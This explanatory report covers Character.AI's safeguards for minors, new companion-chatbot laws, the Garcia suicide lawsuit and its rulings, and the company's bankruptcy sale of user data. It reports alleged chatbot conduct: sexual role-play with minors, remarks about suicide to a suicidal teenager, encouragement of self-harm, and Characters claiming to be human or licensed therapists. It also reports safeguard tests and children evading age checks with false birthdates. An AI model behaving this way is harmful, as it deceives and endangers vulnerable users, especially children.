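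If the dates are right, all this happened after the company had introduced its teenage model, new filters and pop-up. The exchanges are also explicit enough that a keyword list ought to catch them. But they are limited evidence about minors, because the state alleges that at least some of the users were children without giving every age, and a failure on an adult's account would reveal little about the teenage model. Horwitz adds that the circumstances in which the chats arose are unclear. The app has let users rewrite a Character's replies, so users may have written some of the text themselves.

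Coleman alleges in his complaint that children could still reach open-ended chat after the ban by entering a false birthdate. He does so "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for a claim the plaintiff expects to prove later. His best support is the *60 Minutes* broadcast, whose researchers got in with a fake age. It aired on 7 December 2025, twelve days after the cut-off. But Coleman says only that the investigation took place after the company announced its changes, so some of the testing may have happened before they took full effect.

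The pleading is careless in places. It alleges that the app lacks parental controls, but 40 pages later describes Parental Insights and how children get around it. A more serious allegation is that the company kept usage figures by age group, including for children under 13, whom its terms excluded.

In January, a spokesperson said the company was "reviewing the allegations" and had invested significantly in safety features for under-18s, according to an email quoted in Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). The company did not immediately respond to Reuters in October. The day after the Reuters report, Oberoi (2026) wrote in Android Authority's *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that he had tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and couldn't.

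That result is mildly encouraging, but Oberoi doesn't give the number of attempts or the type of account. If one conversation in a hundred went wrong in this way, a tester who tried 20 would miss the problem 82% of the time. In Futurism's tests, a single failure was enough to show a fault, because the safeguard should appear every time. An outsider can't determine how often the current app fails by chatting with it for an afternoon, but the company could show this by publishing how often its classifiers and pop-ups miss conversations that human reviewers judge dangerous.

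### Objections to the ban

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that children who detach from a companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide. She asked parents to watch for emotional changes in the following weeks. Sewell's death after five days cut off from Dany is a reason to take her warning seriously, although the separation was not his only trouble that week.

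Character.AI responded with a shrinking daily limit, which gave users 27 days before the chats ended. That is better than an overnight cut-off, but less time with Dany each day would not have given Sewell anyone else to talk to. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, adults who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, though most had used them for work and had little attachment to lose. The stronger reply to Halpern's worry about separation is that delaying it gives the attachment longer to grow. She seems right that the company should end the chats and prepare the families.

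Teenagers can also switch to other apps. Character.AI described its decision as more conservative than its peers' policies, which implies that other apps would still accept them. Some will go to general assistants, which raise similar concerns. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over ChatGPT's effect on children, seeking penalties and court-ordered safeguards. The ease of switching is a good reason to want rules that cover the whole market, though it is a poor reason for one company to keep serving minors a product it no longer considers suitable for them. Kentucky raises a related concern, that Character.AI could reverse its voluntary measures at any time.

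Age checks also reduce adults' privacy. Adults whom the model wrongly classifies as minors must submit a picture of their face, and perhaps an identity document, to keep using an app on which they may have discussed their sex lives or illnesses. The company says it never sees the documents, and because the checks are done in stages, most adults never have to send one. This reduces the privacy risk, but the first stage still profiles users by the Characters they choose.

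Others thought the ban was too narrow. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the ban, but that it raised questions about age checks and the broader harms of chatbots. Because the ban covers only minors, an isolated user regains full access at 18.

### What the state laws require

Two of the first American laws on companion chatbots took effect around the time of the ban. New York's, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The law covers minors but has no special rules for them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000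 a day for violations.

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person could think otherwise. They may not offer a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

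Character.AI's voluntary measures already went further than much of what these laws require. Its notice appears after an hour, sooner than either state's reminder, and it introduced reports to parents and ended open-ended chat for minors, which neither law requires. SB 243 would not by itself stop a chatbot from playing a 14-year-old's devoted girlfriend for ten months, if it obeyed the limits on sexual content and reminded him every three hours that it was a machine.

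The crisis rules have the same weakness as the pop-up. They call for a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts but don't specify how indirect an expression can be and still count. From July 2027, California operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. The number of referrals will measure how often a safeguard worked as designed, but not how many people needed a referral and didn't get one.

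A company's duties can also depend on whether it "knows" that a user is a minor. A company that asks only for a birthdate can say it didn't know a user was 14, while one that builds a model to estimate ages gains that knowledge and the duties that follow from it. Colorado partly closed this gap in its privacy law with a 2024 amendment that also covers platforms that wilfully disregard a user's age. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025) explored what that standard could mean in practice by examining Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI for signs of age already within the platforms' reach, such as declared birthdates and age-related data in network traffic. Under a rule like Colorado's, a platform that ignores such signs takes a legal risk.

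### Federal proposals and the FTC

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, saying its restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors. Two weeks later, on 28 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced the GUARD Act, a proposal to ban companies nationwide from providing AI companions to minors. Character.AI announced its own ban the next day. As introduced, the bill would also require companies to verify every user's age by something better than a typed birthdate, and chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. It would create criminal penalties for knowingly offering minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct, or for offering chatbots that encourage suicide.

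The Federal Trade Commission had begun its own inquiry that September. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce their age limits. The commission used its power to study an industry. Such a study can lead to a public report or inform a later case, but it carries no penalty for what the companies reveal. Its questions still cover the companies' own records of how often their safeguards fail, which is evidence the public tests lack.

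## Who is liable: the Garcia lawsuit, the free-speech defence and the bankruptcy

Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. American courts have rarely let families recover damages for harm done by words, so she built her case on the claim that the app was a badly designed product.

### What Garcia claimed

Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. Under strict liability, the plaintiff must prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless. Garcia alleged a design defect, which plaintiffs in many US courts show by pointing to a safer design the maker could have used. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) lists several changes she proposed: a compulsory subscription fee to keep children out, warnings and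 an easy way to report harm, parental controls, and the removal of the features that make Characters seem human.

A fee would probably not have kept Sewell out, because he was already paying for a subscription. Parental controls are more relevant to his case. Federal rules of evidence would have barred Garcia from using the company's later reports to parents to prove that the original design was defective. But if the company had denied that a safer design was feasible, she could have used the reports to show that it was.

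She also claimed that the defendants were negligent, failed to warn families of dangers they knew about, and were liable for wrongful death. Under Florida's consumer-protection law, she claimed that the company deceived users with Characters that insisted they were real people or posed as licensed therapists. That claim doesn't require the app to be a product. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Miller and Lennett that the deception claim was plausible, but that suing over injuries would be hard because courts don't usually treat such software as a product.

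Garcia argued that Google, which didn't run the app, was in effect a co-creator because it had contributed money, staff, intellectual property and AI technology.

### Why Section 230 hardly came up

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post there. It is the main reason a family usually can't sue a social network over a message another user wrote. Roose thought the law might protect AI-generated text less, since the company's own model writes the words. Calo said, "I don't think Character.AI can hide behind Section 230."

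No user wrote the chatbot's replies, though the company could have argued that a user wrote the description of Daenerys and that Sewell wrote half of the conversation. The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the judge's order doesn't discuss Section 230.

### What Judge Conway decided

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed almost all of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to continue. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

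Conway held that the app is a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Courts don't generally treat ideas or words as products, and they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. Conway followed a Florida ruling against the ride-hailing company Lyft, in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. She classed the missing age checks and reporting tools, the Characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content as matters of design, and the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as ideas or expressions.

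Garcia could therefore use the final exchange, the most shocking evidence in the case, to show what the design had made possible, but she could not treat the Character's words as the defect. This made the exchange the hardest evidence to base a product claim on.

Conway accepted part of the company's free-speech defence, agreeing that it could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage". The defendants had compared the chats to video games, which the First Amendment protects, but she found that they had not adequately explained how the two were alike. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether any human makes an expressive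 choice when a platform leaves the decision to a language model.

The claims against Google survived on two theories. The first is that Google made a defective component, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google helped integrate it into the app. The second is that Google aided and abetted the wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of it and substantial help with it. Conway inferred possible knowledge from research by Google's employees on the dangers of its earlier chatbot technology, and found substantial help in the specialised computing services Google supplied. Garcia herself dropped Alphabet from the suit. The founders disputed the court's authority over them, and Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that.

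Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She reasoned that Florida law requires extreme conduct, typically including offensive physical contact, whereas everything here had happened through a screen. She added that even if the conduct was outrageous, it was directed at Sewell, and his mother was not there to witness it.

The order did not find that Character.AI made a defective product or that chatbots have no free-speech protection. Conway had heard no witnesses, and she left open the possibility of changing her mind about speech. Other judges may find a trial court's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

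### Are a chatbot's words speech?

The company's lawyer, Jonathan Blavin, argued that the First Amendment protects speech even when the speaker has no rights. His examples, according to Barron, included the works of dead writers and foreign propaganda that Americans are entitled to read. Precedent in cases about suicide and violence also favoured the company. Parents had lost lawsuits against Ozzy Osbourne over the song "Suicide Solution", and against the makers of Dungeons & Dragons and the video game Mortal Kombat.

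Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, sided with the company because of what a government could do if chatbot output were not speech. He asked Barron to imagine a law forbidding AI to criticise the government, which would plainly interfere with the right to read such criticism. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, made a similar argument in a brief supporting the company's request for an early appeal. FIRE (2025) asked whether officials could make every AI system erase the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from a student's research.

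FIRE also argued that a chatbot's output expresses choices made by its developers, who select the training material and tune the replies, and by the user who prompts it. This argument supports a company's First Amendment defence but could weaken its protection under Section 230, which covers only liability for other people's words. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that the defendants stressed listeners' rights partly to avoid saying who the publisher was, and that they gave up some of their best arguments by doing so.

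Shannon Vallor, an AI ethicist at the University of Edinburgh, called the company's position "absurd", arguing that a persona performs no expressive act and only turns probabilities into text. Lawrence Solum, who wrote about free-speech rights for AI in 1992, told Barron that chatbots lack the consciousness and autonomy that expressive speech requires. A law clinic at the University of Colorado made the point about intent in a brief for three youth organisations, and added that copyright law doesn't protect works without a human author, as Grigic explains in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*.

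The copyright comparison is weak. Copyright exists to reward authors, so requiring an author makes sense, but free speech also protects readers. Volokh's imaginary law would harm readers just as much if no human had meant the criticism it bans. Vallor and Solum may be right about what happens inside a chatbot and still be wrong about what the First Amendment covers. Conway's reliance on Barrett is also open to criticism. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that Barrett wrote only for herself, and about software that sorts other people's posts rather than writing new text. A higher court would probably have called the output speech.

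But that wouldn't have ended the case. FIRE argues that chatbot output must be speech because people have sued over defamatory chatbot replies, and only speech can defame. But defamation also shows that a speaker can be liable for speech. It is a narrow, long-established exception, and courts have been reluctant to create new ones for songs and games. Still, Osbourne's song was the same for everyone who played it, whereas Dany generated its replies for one boy who had told it that he wanted to die. FIRE answers that interactive fiction is nothing new, which is true of books with several endings, but such a book collects no information about its reader.

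A court could also have avoided the problem by sticking to design. Goldman thinks this is impossible, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He is right about some of Garcia's examples, such as a Character saying "uhm", which is both design and expression. But a court can decide whether an app should check ages or tell a parent how long a child spends on it without judging any dialogue. Goldman argues that the First Amendment rules out compulsory age checks online "until we hear otherwise". In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites, so the First Amendment does not rule out all such checks, though a chatbot for general use is a different case.

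### Would a safer app have saved him?

At trial, Garcia would have had to persuade a jury that the defects more likely than not helped cause her son's death. According to Miller and Lennett, she relied on his rapid decline after he started using the app, his therapist's assessment that addiction caused it, and his last conversation with the chatbot. The therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media, so the assessment is doubtful evidence that the app's defects contributed to his death.

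The jury would have had to consider each alleged defect separately, because a defect that made no difference can't be a cause. On the failure to warn, for example, Garcia said she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the dangers, and Conway accepted this for the time being. But under Florida law, a missing warning is not the cause of an injury if the person wouldn't have read it. Goldman asks whether Garcia would have seen one, since she didn't use the app. She might have been more likely to see a stricter age rating. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children of 12.

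A crisis pop-up would probably have appeared when Sewell wrote openly about suicide, but the defence could have pointed out that he dismissed a therapist Character that suggested a hotline. The case for parental reports is stronger, because parents as watchful as his would probably have acted on one. It is much less certain that this would have saved him, since taking away his phone was also an attempt to help.

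The company could have pointed to his depression, his trouble at school and the gun. None of these would automatically have defeated the claim, because a death can have several legal causes and Florida juries can divide fault by percentage. The defence would have tried to show that the app's share of the fault was small or could not be proved. The messages that Garcia said the company was withholding might have helped either side.

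### The settlement

In January 2026, before a jury had heard any of these arguments, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases brought by families, including Garcia's, which had been due for trial that November. Dupré (2026) reported in Futurism that the amount was undisclosed. A settlement spares a family from having the worst months of their child's life argued over in court, and guarantees them something in a case they might have lost. It also meant that the allegations Conway had ruled on were never proved.

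Google's potential liability may matter most to other companies. Goldman warned that Conway's reasoning could make any firm that supplies a language model strictly liable for what someone else builds with it. That warning goes further than the order, which relied on allegations that Google had helped to integrate the technology and knew its dangers. But a supplier that works closely with a customer can't be sure when it would be liable, and because of the settlement, the court won't resolve that question in this case.

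### Bankruptcy and the sale of the app

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed its failure on high development costs. Dupré also found that it earned too little to cover the cost of running the service. The lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy but were not its only cause.

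A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with unresolved claims must generally seek payment from whatever it has left, after lenders who hold collateral. Character.AI also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). After such a sale, a family harmed earlier would normally have to seek payment from the sale money, not from the new owner. The new owner would still be liable for its own conduct. The pause doesn't usually protect others, such as Google or the founders. A state can generally keep enforcing its consumer laws, as Kentucky is trying to do, but it can't collect penalties outside the bankruptcy.

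Forty states and the District of Columbia objected to the rules for the sale. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule their objections, but the company dropped a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*).

The chats themselves became the states' main concern. The states counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI chose it. Shannon required Character.AI to reveal the bidder's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The opening offer was $10 million and put no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI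 will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

Character.AI announced on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid the company valued at over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, and some of the company's legal claims, for $20 million. The two sales would raise about $45 million in cash, less than the reported debts even before lawyers' fees, so people with unpaid claims against the company may recover only part of what they are owed.

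The winning bid excludes the accounts of users under 18 and the data associated with them. This is a real concession, but if the company's age model has mistaken a child for an adult, that child's account and data would still go to the buyer. The buyer also gets the AI models, which retain patterns learned from users' chats. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built those models and whether it had the right to use the data. In her lawsuit, Garcia had similarly asked for an end to the use of her son's data in training.

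Both sales still need approval from the court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. The company expects to complete the sales around the end of that month.

### The cases against OpenAI

The next rulings on these questions may come from suits against OpenAI. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued the company in California over her daughter's suicide, one of a growing number of such cases, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks other plaintiffs will probably use that suit as a model whether or not it succeeds.

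A widow claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In October 2026 she replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her case is harder than Garcia's in one respect, because her husband's death resulted from another person's decision to kill. Conway's order gives her an argument on speech, but the judge in her case is free to reject it.
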